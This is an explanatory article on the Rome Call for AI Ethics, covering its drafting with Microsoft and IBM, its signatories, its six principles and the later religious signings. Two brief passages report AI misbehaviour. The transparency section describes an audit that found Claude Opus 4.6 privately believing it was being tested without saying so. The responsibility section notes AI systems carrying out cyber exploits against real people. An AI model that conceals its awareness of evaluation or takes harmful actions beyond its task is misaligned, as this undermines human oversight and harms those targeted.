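# The Rome Call for AI Ethics

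## How the Call was written and signed

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a statement, a few pages long, about how people should design, distribute and use artificial intelligence. Five people signed it in Rome on 28 February 2020: a Vatican archbishop, one senior executive each from Microsoft and IBM, the head of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and an Italian minister. The *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (Pontifical Academy for Life, 2020) has an introduction, three chapters on ethics, education and rights, and six closing principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The Call is a voluntary pledge, and no court enforces it.

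The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican body that advises on the ethics of life and medicine, drafted the Call and promotes it. That remit made it an unlikely sponsor for a technology charter, and it took on the role partly because of a papal letter and partly because of a chance contact with Microsoft.

### From bioethics to AI

The Academy dates from 1994 and has traditionally dealt with abortion, prenatal diagnosis, euthanasia, palliative care and stem cells. In January 2019, for its twenty-fifth anniversary, Pope Francis sent it a letter, *Humana Communitas*, asking it to think about "emerging and converging" technologies, which include computing, biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics. The next month he spoke to its members at an assembly on robots (Francis 2019, *Robo Ethics, address of Pope Francis*).

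Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the Academy's president, explained why the Academy had taken up AI at a press conference three days before the signing. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020), Paglia argued that important medical, economic and social decisions now combine human will with the output of algorithms, which makes it harder to foresee their effects and to settle who is responsible for them. On this view, a body that exists to protect human life cannot limit itself to medicine. As a second reason, Paglia mentioned almost in passing that the people directly concerned with AI had invited the Academy to take up the subject.

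The invitation matters because Francis's letter cannot fully explain how the Call came about. Microsoft's contact with the Academy's circle began in 2017 or 2018, depending on the account, before he wrote the letter. Paglia also had his own motive. The Washington Post (2024) reported that he was interested in widening the Academy's remit beyond issues such as stem cell research.

### Microsoft, IBM and the draft

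Church officials and technology leaders had been meeting in Rome since about 2016 in a series called the Minerva Dialogues. Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026) names former Google head Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman as participants. The Call came about separately, through Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who studied engineering before entering the order and teaches moral theology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome.

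In the New York Times profile *The friar who became the Vatican's go-to guy on AI*, Horowitz (2024) traces the connection to a talk on AI ethics that Benanti gave in 2017 at the Italian embassy to the Holy See. Microsoft officials in the audience asked to stay in touch. The Washington Post dates the talk to 2018. In both accounts, Paglia became involved next, and Horowitz adds that Benanti's Microsoft contacts then asked for help arranging a meeting between the Pope and Brad Smith, the company's president.

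That meeting took place on 13 February 2019 and lasted about thirty minutes, according to The Star's *Pope discusses ethics of artificial intelligence with Microsoft chief* (2019). Benanti, who was there to translate the technical terms, told Horowitz that Francis did not at first realise what Microsoft did. The Pope warmed to Smith when Smith took from his pocket one of Francis's speeches on social media, with the worrying passages marked. Smith and Paglia also told Francis about a joint 6,000-euro prize for the best doctoral dissertation on AI and ethics. The Jesuit magazine America (2019) reported that the winner would present the thesis at the Academy's assembly in February 2020, and that Smith planned to attend. The assembly, already planned a year ahead, became the occasion for signing the Call, and Smith was one of the signers.

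How IBM became involved is less well documented. In Reuters' *Pope to endorse principles on AI ethics with Microsoft, IBM*, John Kelly III, an IBM executive vice president, said the initiative grew out of worries Francis had voiced about AI, above all whether it would reach everyone or widen the gap between rich and poor. He also mentioned a September meeting at an IBM research centre in the United States, where Vatican officials brought up job losses.

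The Academy wrote the text with help. McCormick (2020), in *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics*, a Wall Street Journal article from the day of the signing, reported that Microsoft had hosted representatives of the Academy and given them feedback during the drafting. Paglia (2020), in *2020 General Assembly of the Pontifical Academy For Life Opening Address*, credited leading experts on the subject and some of the Academy's members. The draft then went to the Vatican's Secretary of State for approval, and to the other Vatican departments that deal with the issues in it.

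Neither McCormick nor Paglia identifies a sentence that Microsoft asked for or had removed, so the company's influence on the wording is hard to judge and may have been slight. Still, Microsoft was one of the companies making the promises, and it commented on them before they were final. That is ordinary practice for a consensus document, but it is also a reason to read the softer phrases with some care.

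Paglia anticipated the objection and told the assembly that the Academy had not sought money from Microsoft or IBM and was not creating commercial partnerships or sponsoring anyone. He added that the Call was a set of shared commitments that the Academy had proposed, not one of its official texts. Catholic News Agency (2020) reported that in the same week the Bambino Gesù children's hospital in Rome, which belongs to the Holy See, announced a project with IBM to build an AI database for research on brain tumours and rare diseases. The hospital is separate from the Academy, and no report links its deal to IBM's signing of the Call. But Paglia's assurance covered only the Academy, not IBM's business with other parts of the Holy See.

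### What each side stood to gain

The Call appealed to the Church partly as a source of authority. The Washington Post described AI as an opening for an institution diminished by its handling of clerical sexual abuse. According to Fox Business' *Vatican joins IBM, Microsoft to call for facial recognition regulation*, Vatican officials also wanted to influence the people building the technology, whatever their religion, and hoped to gather material for a possible papal document on AI. Leo XIV, Francis's successor, eventually released such a document, an encyclical, in May 2026.

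The companies had more immediate interests. In the Fortune article *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*, Kahn (2020) pointed out that both were counting on AI services and cloud computing for revenue. Microsoft had also recently won a large Pentagon cloud contract, and Kahn thought some of its uses might conflict with the Vatican's principles. Governments were starting to consider regulation, and a moral endorsement from the Vatican would help a company that wanted the public to trust it. Microsoft, which had a global lobbying operation under Smith, knew the value of such an endorsement. Smith gave the Washington Post a loftier explanation, comparing a church that crosses national borders with software that does the same. The two accounts could both be true, since a company can want both guidance and good publicity.

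Some Christians doubted that the Church was gaining more from the exchange than the companies were. Within weeks of the signing, a commentator for Mind Matters (2020) questioned whether the Church should partner with IBM and Microsoft on technology regulation. The commentator granted that Christian theology has useful things to offer on AI, but argued that the Vatican weakens its voice on matters such as abortion and sex slavery when it issues statements on topics where it has no special insight.

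### The signing

The Academy's assembly ran from 26 to 28 February 2020. Its workshop, "The 'Good' Algorithm?", drew 356 participants from 41 countries, according to Catholic News Agency. The programme from the Pontifical Academy for Life (2020) lists two days of talks inside the Vatican on ethics, health and law. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi spoke on what kind of ethics AI needs, Robin Wang gave a Daoist view, and the Nobel laureate Shinya Yamanaka lectured on medicine.

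On the Friday the meeting moved to an auditorium on Via della Conciliazione, just outside the Vatican on Italian soil, for a public event called "renAIssance". In an interview in *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tews, 2025), Benanti said that the organisers chose the location partly for logistical reasons, and that they preferred the name "Rome Call" to "Vatican Call" because they wanted a non-denominational text that almost anyone could accept.

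In his speech that morning Paglia (2020), in *2020 General Assembly of The Pontifical Academy for Life*, compared the moment to the years after the Second World War, when the experience of totalitarian rule led to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This time, he argued, people should act before the damage. RenAIssance Foundation's *The First Signatories*, the official list, gives five names:

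- Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, president of the Pontifical Academy for Life
- Brad Smith, president of Microsoft
- John Kelly III, executive vice president of IBM
- Qu Dongyu, director-general of FAO
- Paola Pisano, Italy's minister of innovation

Pisano may have joined late. Two days earlier Paglia had named only Smith, Kelly and Qu as the first outside signers, and the programme does not list Pisano as a speaker.

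Press accounts disagree about whether David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, signed the Call. He did not, and the Parliament is not a first signatory. Kahn lists Sassoli as a signer and leaves Pisano out, but according to the official list, Pisano signed, while Sassoli attended and gave an address. The press release from the day, which the RenAIssance Foundation reposted as *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), also names Sassoli only as a participant. The mistake is understandable because Paglia's speech listed the European Parliament, "represented by its President", alongside FAO as a participating institution.

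Pope Francis did not sign the Call either. He was due to receive the participants at noon but cancelled because he was unwell, and Paglia read his address in the Clementine Hall of the Vatican. In the address, *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly of the Pontifical Academy* (Francis, 2020), he refers to "the Call that you have signed today" and expresses support for the signers' work. He thus endorsed the Call without signing it, and Vatican News' *PAV marks first anniversary of “Rome Call AI” document* (2021) also used the word "endorsed" a year later. Benanti's remark to Tews that the first signature was the Catholic Church's is therefore imprecise, since Paglia signed as president of the Academy.

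### One list among many

By early 2020, governments, companies and campaign groups had been publishing AI principles for about three years. Kahn noted that in the month before the signing, the European Union had issued a white paper on AI strategy and regulation, and the US Department of Defense had adopted its own ethical guidelines. Microsoft and IBM already belonged to the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group with its own principles. Google, Facebook and Amazon were also members, but none of them signed in Rome.

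Kelly nonetheless thought the Call was new for the Vatican. He told McCormick that the Vatican had published position papers before, on the environment for example, but that he knew of no earlier case in which it had issued definite guidelines for a technology or invited a big technology company to sign. He did not claim that the Call's principles differed from everyone else's. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, a Jesuit institution, thought the Vatican's involvement could matter, and told McCormick that people in the industry, Catholic or not, were interested in what the Church had to say.

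### Algorethics

The Call's distinctive term is "algorethics" (spelled "algor-ethics" in the signed text), which joins "algorithm" and "ethics". The Washington Post credits Benanti with coining it. Francis had already taken up the idea by November 2019, in an address to a congress on protecting children online.

Benanti's version is the most technical. At the February press conference he argued that a machine also chooses on the basis of values, but in the form of numbers. For it to serve the common good, he said, people have to express ethical values in a form it can process, making judgements of good and bad "computable". Francis's address describes something closer to oversight, a discipline that would ensure "a competent and shared review" of how people and technology interact, and that could carry Catholic social principles such as human dignity and solidarity into digital systems. Paglia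 emphasized timing. He wanted ethics considered from the moment people choose which projects to fund, because he thought appealing to principles after a product is packaged is almost useless.

The signed text uses the term more loosely. It first equates an "algor-ethical" vision with "ethics by design", which is close to Paglia's position, but a few lines later it defines algor-ethics as the ethical use of AI according to the six principles. A company could accept that second definition without attempting anything like the translation into numbers Benanti intended. This probably made the text easier to sign, but it also means that outsiders can learn little about a signatory's engineering from its commitment to "algorethics".

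Benanti has never treated a pledge as sufficient. Horowitz reports that Benanti does not believe the industry can regulate itself, and that Benanti says Microsoft does not pay him. He joined the UN's advisory body on AI in October 2023 and has also advised the Italian government.

### The RenAIssance Foundation

The Call had no organisation of its own for its first year. On 12 April 2021, Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation at Paglia's proposal. ANSA's *Vatican sets up AI foundation* (2021) reported the news five weeks later. The foundation is a non-profit with legal personality under canon law, the Church's legal system, and is based at the Academy in Vatican City. The Holy See Press Office (2024) describes it as the Academy's "instrumental entity", meaning that it is an arm of the Academy and not an independent monitor. Its name repeats the pun from the 2020 event. Benanti explained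 in Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics* that the capital "AI" in the middle stands for a second Renaissance, with human beings again at the centre.

The RenAIssance Foundation's main job is to spread the Call. Its *Mission Report* (2024) lists new signatures first among its tasks, as a "lever" for getting developers to adopt algorethics, followed by meetings between companies, governments, universities and religions. The Foundation also raises money and runs a small study centre, whose first paper, in April 2023, was about using AI to manage migration. Paglia was the Foundation's first president and Benanti its scientific director. By October 2025 Renzo Pegoraro, who had been the Academy's chancellor when the Call was signed, had succeeded Paglia as head of both the Foundation and the Academy.

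## What the six principles require

The six principles take up fewer than a hundred words at the end of the signed text, and the Call's own website words them differently. The website's summary, on its page *The call*, is often stricter. In the summary, the signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles, while in the signed text the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote algorethics. A later brochure from the Pontifical Academy for Life prints the two versions one directly after the other, without commenting on the difference. This section starts with the longer text, including the three chapters that lead up to the principles, because that is the version the first signatories signed.

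### Ethics, education and rights

The ethics chapter starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. People are born free and equal, so algorithms must not discriminate by race, sex, religion or any other ground the Declaration lists. The chapter then sets three conditions for counting new technology as progress: it must include everyone, aim at the good of humanity and of each person, and care for the planet. The environmental condition mentions sustainable food systems, a subject close to FAO's work, but gives no figure for energy use or emissions. The six principles also don't mention the environment.

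Two sentences in this chapter are firmer than most of the principles. One prohibits using AI to exploit people, especially the most vulnerable, and the other states that each person "must be aware" when dealing with a machine. A company would have to label its customer-service chatbot, and a line buried in the terms of service would probably not be enough, since few customers would read it. It is less clear how the rule applies to an employee who sends customers replies that a model wrote.

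The education chapter mostly concerns governments and schools. It proposes curricula that combine the humanities with science and technology, offline services for elderly people during the move to online services, and AI tools that help people with disabilities study and work. A software company could pay for courses or build such tools, but the chapter sets few requirements for it.

The rights chapter deals most directly with law. Signatories agree that legal regulation is indispensable "in some cases", and that governments should develop new rules for technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights. Facial recognition is the only example given. The Call supports regulation, not a ban, so a police force that used facial recognition under a carefully drafted law could claim to be consistent with it. Kahn noted that campaigners had criticised earlier charters for avoiding explicit prohibitions,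 including on facial recognition in government surveillance. The same criticism applies to the Call, although it does name the technology.

The chapter also introduces a "duty of explanation", under which people should be able to understand the criteria an algorithm applies, its purpose and its objectives. The duty is tentative, since signatories agree only that it is essential "to consider some form of" it. The next sentence is firmer, stating that systems "must be able to offer individuals information" on the logic behind decisions.

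### Transparency

The signed wording is "in principle, AI systems must be explainable". "In principle" could mean "as a general rule", which allows exceptions, or that an explanation has to be possible even if nobody gives one. In the website summary, AI systems must be "understandable to all", with no exceptions.

Kahn objected to the signed wording on the day of the ceremony, noting that some of the most effective algorithms are very hard for people to interpret and that some prominent researchers feared a strict requirement would delay useful applications in fields such as medicine. Kahn also pointed out that the document does not specify whether a system must be understandable to its creators, its users or the people its output affects. The rights chapter partly answers this second objection because it mentions information for individuals, but it does not specify how much they should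 get.

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, make both problems worse. Nobody writes a rule for each answer. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and every output comes from arithmetic across those numbers. Suppose an employer uses such a model to rank job applicants, and a rejected applicant asks why. There are at least three things the employer might offer:

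- A general description of the system: what it is for, what information it received and what data its maker used in training. This is close to what IBM already promised in its Principles for Trust and Transparency, and it is feasible today.
- The model's own stated reasons. These are easy to get and usually fluent, but they may not match what actually produced the ranking.
- An account of the computation itself, which researchers cannot yet give in full for any large model.

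Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside these models, have become less ambitious about the third. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained that the AI company Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms completely, but had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that models increasingly reason without writing the steps down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so its written reasoning is a less complete record of how it reaches its answers. A year earlier, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar move at Google DeepMind away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

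Partial explanations are improving, though. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in plain language, and a second to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the activity. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. However, the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so auditors still have to check them by other means.

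Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, the basic units of these networks, in modern language models. In preliminary audits of one open model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the units examined had one main function. That would help researchers, but the job applicant, given a list of what each neuron responds to, still would not know which part of the application counted against her.

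A developer can therefore meet a weak reading of the signed text by describing the system honestly and giving specialists the means to inspect it. If "understandable" covers why a model gave a particular answer, no developer of a large language model can currently meet the website's version. Microsoft's book *The Future Computed* (2018) suggests checking whether a model that is easier to understand could replace a complex one. This might well be possible for some uses, such as ranking job applicants.

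### Inclusion

The inclusion principle says signatories must consider everyone's needs, so that all can benefit and have "the best possible conditions to express themselves and develop". A developer following it would look for people whom a product excludes, such as deaf users of a voice assistant, and involve them in the design. Microsoft had described a similar practice, citing live transcription and image recognition as AI that already helps people with disabilities.

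The wording of the inclusion principle gives little guidance when inclusion costs money. A company might find that adding a language with 50,000 speakers to its translation tool would never pay for itself. If it studies the question and decides against adding the language, it has taken those speakers' needs into consideration, but they still do not benefit. The website summary replaces the whole principle with a ban on discrimination. The ban is firmer but narrower, and it does not resolve such cases either, because a company can leave people out without discriminating against them in the usual sense.

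### Responsibility

The signed text requires those who design and deploy AI to "proceed with responsibility and transparency". This concerns how they work, so a developer could satisfy it by keeping records, reviewing risks before release and disclosing faults. It does not guarantee that anyone will be held accountable for a bad result.

The website summary says that "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does". The website now puts this sentence under the heading "Accountability", while the brochure keeps "Responsibility". This requirement is probably the largest change of meaning between the Call and its summary, and it may go further than Microsoft, one of the first signatories, wanted the law to go. Microsoft's 2018 book argued that negligence law is the best way to deal with injuries from AI. Under negligence law, a company pays only if it failed to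 take reasonable care, so if the developer, the seller and the user were all careful and someone was still hurt, there might be nobody to hold liable.

AI agents carry out tasks with little supervision, which makes them more likely to do something that neither their developer nor their customer asked for. Lindsey reported that Claude and other systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems. The rule on the Rome Call website requires someone to take responsibility for such actions, but it does not identify that person or specify whether they must pay compensation, repair the damage or only admit fault.

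### Impartiality

The core of the fourth principle is "Do not create or act according to bias", and the website version is nearly identical. A developer would have to check whether the training data represents the people the system will judge, and compare the system's results across groups. Microsoft gave the example of a hiring tool that learns from employment records that most software developers are male, and then favours men.

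That case is easy because almost everyone would call the result biased, but lending is harder. Suppose a lender's tool screens 1,000 people in each of two groups and flags those it predicts will default. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 400 | 200 |
| Would repay | 600 | 800 |
| Defaulters flagged | 240 | 120 |
| Reliable payers wrongly flagged | 240 | 120 |
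| Share of defaulters caught | 60% | 60% |
| Share of flagged people who would default | 50% | 50% |
| Share of reliable payers wrongly flagged | 40% | 15% |

The lender can argue that the tool is impartial because it catches the same share of defaulters in both groups, and flagged applicants are equally likely to default whichever group they belong to. But reliable payers in the first group are more than twice as likely to be denied a loan as those in the second, and could reasonably call that bias.

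Better intentions would not remove the conflict, because it follows from the arithmetic. Half of the flagged people would repay, so the tool wrongly flags one reliable payer for every defaulter it catches. The first group has more defaulters, hence more wrong flags, and fewer reliable payers among whom to spread them:

- First group: 60% × 400 ÷ 600 = 40%
- Second group: 60% × 200 ÷ 800 = 15%

As long as the default rates differ and some flags are wrong, the lender cannot make all three percentages equal across groups. To lower the first group's 40% to 15% while keeping half its flags correct, the lender could wrongly flag only 90 people in that group. It would then catch only 90 of the group's 400 defaulters, or 22.5%. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and the Call does not say whether the original tool is biased.

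The company documents do not resolve this either. Microsoft wanted people in similar financial circumstances to get the same recommendation, a test the lender's tool might pass. In its book, Microsoft also warned loan officers against treating a "70 percent risk of default" as simply a bad risk, since nearly a third of those applicants would repay. IBM stated that bias "can never be fully eliminated" and that companies must keep working to reduce it. If that is right, no signatory can fully comply with a principle that forbids bias outright, and the practical question is how much bias remains and whom it affects.

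### Reliability

The reliability principle, "AI systems must be able to work reliably," nearly restates its heading, and the website's version, "AI must be reliable," is even closer. Kahn called reliability an ill-defined term because AI researchers disagree about how to measure an algorithm's robustness.

A developer would at least have to test a system in the conditions it will meet, including unusual ones. Even then, the result depends on the choice of test, and the Call gives a hospital no way to tell which test to trust. Microsoft described a research system for deciding whether to admit pneumonia patients to hospital. The system had found in the data that patients with asthma died less often than others. The correlation was accurate, but it existed because doctors treated those patients faster and more thoroughly. If researchers had not noticed this, the system might have recommended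 against admitting people who were in particular danger. It could still have looked reliable if it was tested only on how well it predicted deaths in past records.

### Security and privacy

The last principle is that AI systems "must work securely and respect the privacy of users". For a developer, this means protecting a system against attack and limiting the data it collects, keeps and reveals. The website version of this principle has the same content.

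The word "users" is a problem because the people whose privacy is at stake may not be users. In the lending example, the user is the loan officer, but the private information belongs to the applicant. Someone whose photograph ends up in a facial recognition database may never have used the system. The ethics chapter's concern for vulnerable people supports a generous reading that covers both of them, but the wording of the principle doesn't.

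Privacy can also conflict with impartiality. The lender can discover the gap between 40% and 15% only if it knows which group each applicant belongs to. If the groups are ethnic or religious, it has to collect sensitive information that a lender concerned about privacy would prefer not to hold. The Call does not rank the principles, so the lender has to decide which of the two takes priority.

### What the text leaves out

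The Call does not mention weapons. The nearest passage, in the rights chapter, expresses hope that AI will help to "build and maintain international peace", a goal that both supporters and opponents of military AI could share. The Call also does not address loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against the intentions of the people responsible for them. The introduction mentions technologies that "behave like rational actors", but in the context of a concern that they will gradually replace people.

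The Call also contains no tests, thresholds or deadlines, and Kahn expected critics to fault it for lacking any means of enforcement. Two lenders could adopt opposite definitions of fairness and both claim to follow it. This can reasonably be defended, because a short general text is easier for a government, a UN agency and two competing companies to sign, and technical limits written in early 2020 would have become outdated. But the Call could still have asked for something checkable without setting technical limits, such as a yearly public account of what each signatory had done about each principle.

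### How much was new

Very little in the six principles was new to the companies that signed. Microsoft had published six of its own in 2018. IBM had its three Principles for Trust and Transparency, and its guide for designers, *Everyday Ethics*, listed five further areas of focus. The table matches them by subject rather than wording.

| The Call (2020) | Microsoft (2018) | IBM's two earlier documents |
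|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency | Transparent and explainable technology; explainability |
| Inclusion | Inclusiveness | No separate principle |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Accountability |
| Impartiality | Fairness | Fairness |
| Reliability | Reliability | No separate principle |
| Security and privacy | Privacy and security | Clients own their data; user data rights |

IBM's remaining items were value alignment and the idea that AI should augment human intelligence, not replace it. The second resembles the Call's introduction. Microsoft's list matches the Call's almost one for one. Microsoft's book says "AI systems should be understandable", which is closer to the Call's website summary than to the signed text.

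The list's likeness to Microsoft's own principles is weak evidence that the company, which commented on the draft, supplied it, because the same ideas were common by 2020. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents with ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them published after 2016. They found transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. They counted inclusion and the avoidance of bias, which are separate principles in the Call, under justice and fairness, and security under avoiding harm, which appeared in 60.

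In the press release from the signing, which the RenAIssance Foundation reposted, Paglia called the Call "a first attempt" to formulate ethical criteria with common reference points and values. That is hard to accept as a description of the principles, though it may be fair if Paglia meant a first attempt by this particular group. Jobin and colleagues also found substantial disagreement about what the shared terms meant, why they mattered and how to put them into practice. The Call adopted the same terms and has the same problem.

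The Call's less common content is mostly outside its six principles. Jobin and colleagues found sustainability in only 14 of the 84 documents, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. All three appear in the Call. One of its three conditions for progress is care for the planet, which neither company had made a principle.

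## Who has joined since 2020, and on what terms

Organisations join the Call through the RenAIssance Foundation, the Vatican non-profit that spreads it. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* page describes the applicants it wants. They should have the size or credibility to speed up work on AI ethics in a field such as health, education or food safety, and be able to lead international debate. They should also have shown through past actions that they want to invest in the subject, and have no policies or actions "incompatible with the Call's principles". An organisation that joins takes on four duties:

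- make concrete commitments to apply the principles
- promote the principles in its own field, and involve partners who might also sign
- report what it has done
- give the Call visibility

In return it gets official membership, a place in a network of like-minded organisations and a mention on the website.

These terms go further than the signed text, in which the sponsors only express a desire to work together. But the page sets no deadline or format for the reports, and it doesn't specify who reads them, who checks an applicant's record, or what happens if a signatory later does something incompatible with the principles. FAO's press release *AI Ethics* (2023) states that the Call "binds its signatories to comply", which is too strong for a voluntary pledge with terms this loose.

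There is little public evidence that the reporting duty is followed. The press releases that the RenAIssance Foundation issued between January 2023 and October 2025 announce signings and events, and none presents a signatory's report or a review of one. No refusal or removal is publicly known either. Refusals could have happened quietly, since rejected applicants have no reason to publicize them. Signatories may also have reported privately, but outsiders cannot use private reports to check anything.

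One signatory, the Canadian Council of Churches' working group on faith and the life sciences, does publish what it promised. The Call accepted the group on 15 October 2024. The group promised to continue theological and ethical reflection on AI, teach member denominations about the six principles, and encourage other bodies to sign, including a World Council of Churches group that it planned to approach over 6 to 12 months. It had already co-hosted a webinar on theology and AI. An outsider could check most of this, though it consists of teaching and recruiting. That is reasonable for a church group that builds no AI systems, but a software company could not meet the first duty in the same way.

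As recently as January 2025, the *Join Us* page also invited individuals to join as private endorsers, who had to promote the Call and be willing to report their results at an annual event. The current version addresses only organisations. The foundation's list of *Endorsers* had 19 names in March 2026, about half of them university academics.

### Universities

The first large group signing after 2020 took place at the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic university in Indiana, on 26 and 27 October 2022. The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics* reports that 36 universities sent representatives and eight signed. The eight were Notre Dame, the universities of Florida, Johannesburg and Navarra (in Spain), the Catholic University of Croatia, Poland's SWPS University, Japan's Chuo University and Schiller International University.

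IBM, one of the first signatories, organised the summit with the Academy and Notre Dame, and so helped to recruit others, as signatories are asked to do under the joining terms. In a brainstorming session, participants discussed a shared catalogue of courses, pooled resources, and joint pressure on accrediting bodies to make AI ethics a required subject. Signing did not oblige a university to adopt any of these ideas.

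### The Jewish and Muslim signatures

The Call became an interreligious document on 10 January 2023, at a ceremony in the Vatican. Archbishop Paglia represented the Catholic side, and Chief Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, signed as the Jewish representative.

The Muslim signature is easy to misattribute because the Holy See Press Office had announced that Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah would sign. He chairs the fatwa council of the United Arab Emirates and is president of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, which gathers Islamic scholars to work on conflict and coexistence. He sent a video message instead of attending, and the Forum's secretary-general, Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah, attended on his behalf. Catholic Review's *Artificial intelligence must not hurt the most vulnerable, pope says* names Al Mahfoudh among the three who signed, though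 the Pope's prepared greeting mentions Abdallah.

Francis received the group after the signing. In his address, *To Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting Promoted by the RenAIssance Foundation* (Francis, 2023), he warned against discriminatory uses of AI that harm the most fragile people, giving asylum seekers as an example. He said it was not acceptable for a decision about someone's life and future to be "entrusted to an algorithm".

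The Call itself contains no such rule. An immigration office could let a model decide asylum claims, explain the criteria to each applicant and plausibly claim to meet the signed text. Francis's statement would rule that out, but it does not settle the harder case in which the model only recommends and an overworked official almost always agrees. His successor, Leo XIV, addressed something close to this case at a meeting organised by the Academy. His address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), mentioned people entered in border-control databases or on lists of suspects, and said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective, informed and responsible human control. An official who approves recommendations without reading the file would not meet that standard. Neither pope's words are part of the Call, so signatories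 have not agreed to them.

### Canterbury and Hiroshima

Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed at the Academy's headquarters on 30 April 2024. Vatican News' *Archbishop of Canterbury Justin Welby endorses Rome Call for AI ethics* (2024) describes him as leader of the Anglican Communion, the worldwide family of Anglican churches, but states that he signed for the Church of England. He argued that advances in AI "cannot be the sole property of its developers", a more pointed remark than anything in the inclusion principle.

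Paglia had announced that leaders of Eastern religions would sign in Japan in July 2023. The signing took place a year later, on 10 July 2024, in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park. According to the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), the two-day event involved eleven religions, sixteen new signatories and more than 150 participants from thirteen nations. It names Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and the Bahá'í faith among the Eastern traditions. The Japanese co-organiser's version of the same release, Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), omits Zoroastrianism and adds Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism. Neither version lists all eleven religions.

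Both versions claim that the Call now represents "most people on the planet". The reasoning is that 85% of the world's population identifies with a religious tradition, according to the Pew Research Center, and leaders from all the major religions have signed. This doesn't follow, because most of these traditions have no single head who can commit all their members. A Buddhist leader's signature in Hiroshima does not commit a Buddhist in Thailand. The signatures show that some senior figures in many religions support the text.

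The organisers also presented a Hiroshima Appeal, which called for an immediate end to all armed conflicts. One of the organisers was a commission of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, and Israel was then at war in Gaza. In the organisers' account, the Appeal names no specific conflict, which probably helped them to agree on it.

### The addendum on generative AI

Hiroshima also produced the only known addition to the Call. Paolo Benanti, the friar who helped to start the project, presented an addendum on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video. The text, printed in Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum*, takes the six principles in turn. Three of the six entries add something definite:

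- Transparency: users must be able to recognise machine-made content immediately, however realistic it looks.
- Inclusion: the tools must respect the world's different cultures, traditions and languages.
- Accountability: there should be standards to certify where digital content comes from, and a reliable way to trace its history.

The entries on bias, reliability, and security and privacy mostly repeat the original principles. The addendum also asks people to consider the technology's long-term environmental effects, which the six principles leave out.

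The transparency entry is the most demanding. It goes further than the ethics chapter's rule that people must know when they are dealing with a machine, because it covers the content itself. A developer can label its output, but it cannot guarantee that every later reader will recognise it, because people copy and share content. For example, a company might attach a signed digital record to each image its model makes, showing when and how the model made it. Software that reads such records can identify the image, but a screenshot of the image won't include the record. The problem is worse for plain text, since people can retype or reword it.

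The addendum's status is uncertain. In June 2024 the Holy See Press Office announced that the addendum would "become an integral part" of the Call. Neither that announcement nor the press releases from Hiroshima say whether Microsoft, IBM and the other earlier signatories had to accept it. When Salesforce joined in October 2025, the press release listed the six principles and did not mention the addendum.

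### What the religious signatures add

The signatures of 2023 and 2024 make it more plausible that the principles don't depend on Catholic doctrine. Weisz cited the Jewish teaching that God made human beings in the divine image, and concluded that invention should be blessed but needs moral guidance. Bin Bayyah began with the Quran's encouragement to seek knowledge, and argued that under religion and law, innovation should respect human dignity and protect life. Both arguments still assume a creator, as Catholic teaching does. The Buddhist signatures at Hiroshima are better evidence of independence, because Buddhism does not base its ethics on a creator.

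Still, agreement was easy to reach because the wording is so general. Few people of any faith, or none, would refuse to sign the sentence "AI must be reliable", but those who sign it may still disagree on a hard case, such as which kind of equality a lender should put first. A text that said when a machine may help decide an asylum claim, or whether it may select a target in war, would have been a better test of agreement and would probably have collected fewer signatures. Leo XIV said in his October 2026 speech that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but that institutions are still needed to put them into practice, with shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability. If he is right, another religion's agreement to the principles does little to solve the main problem.

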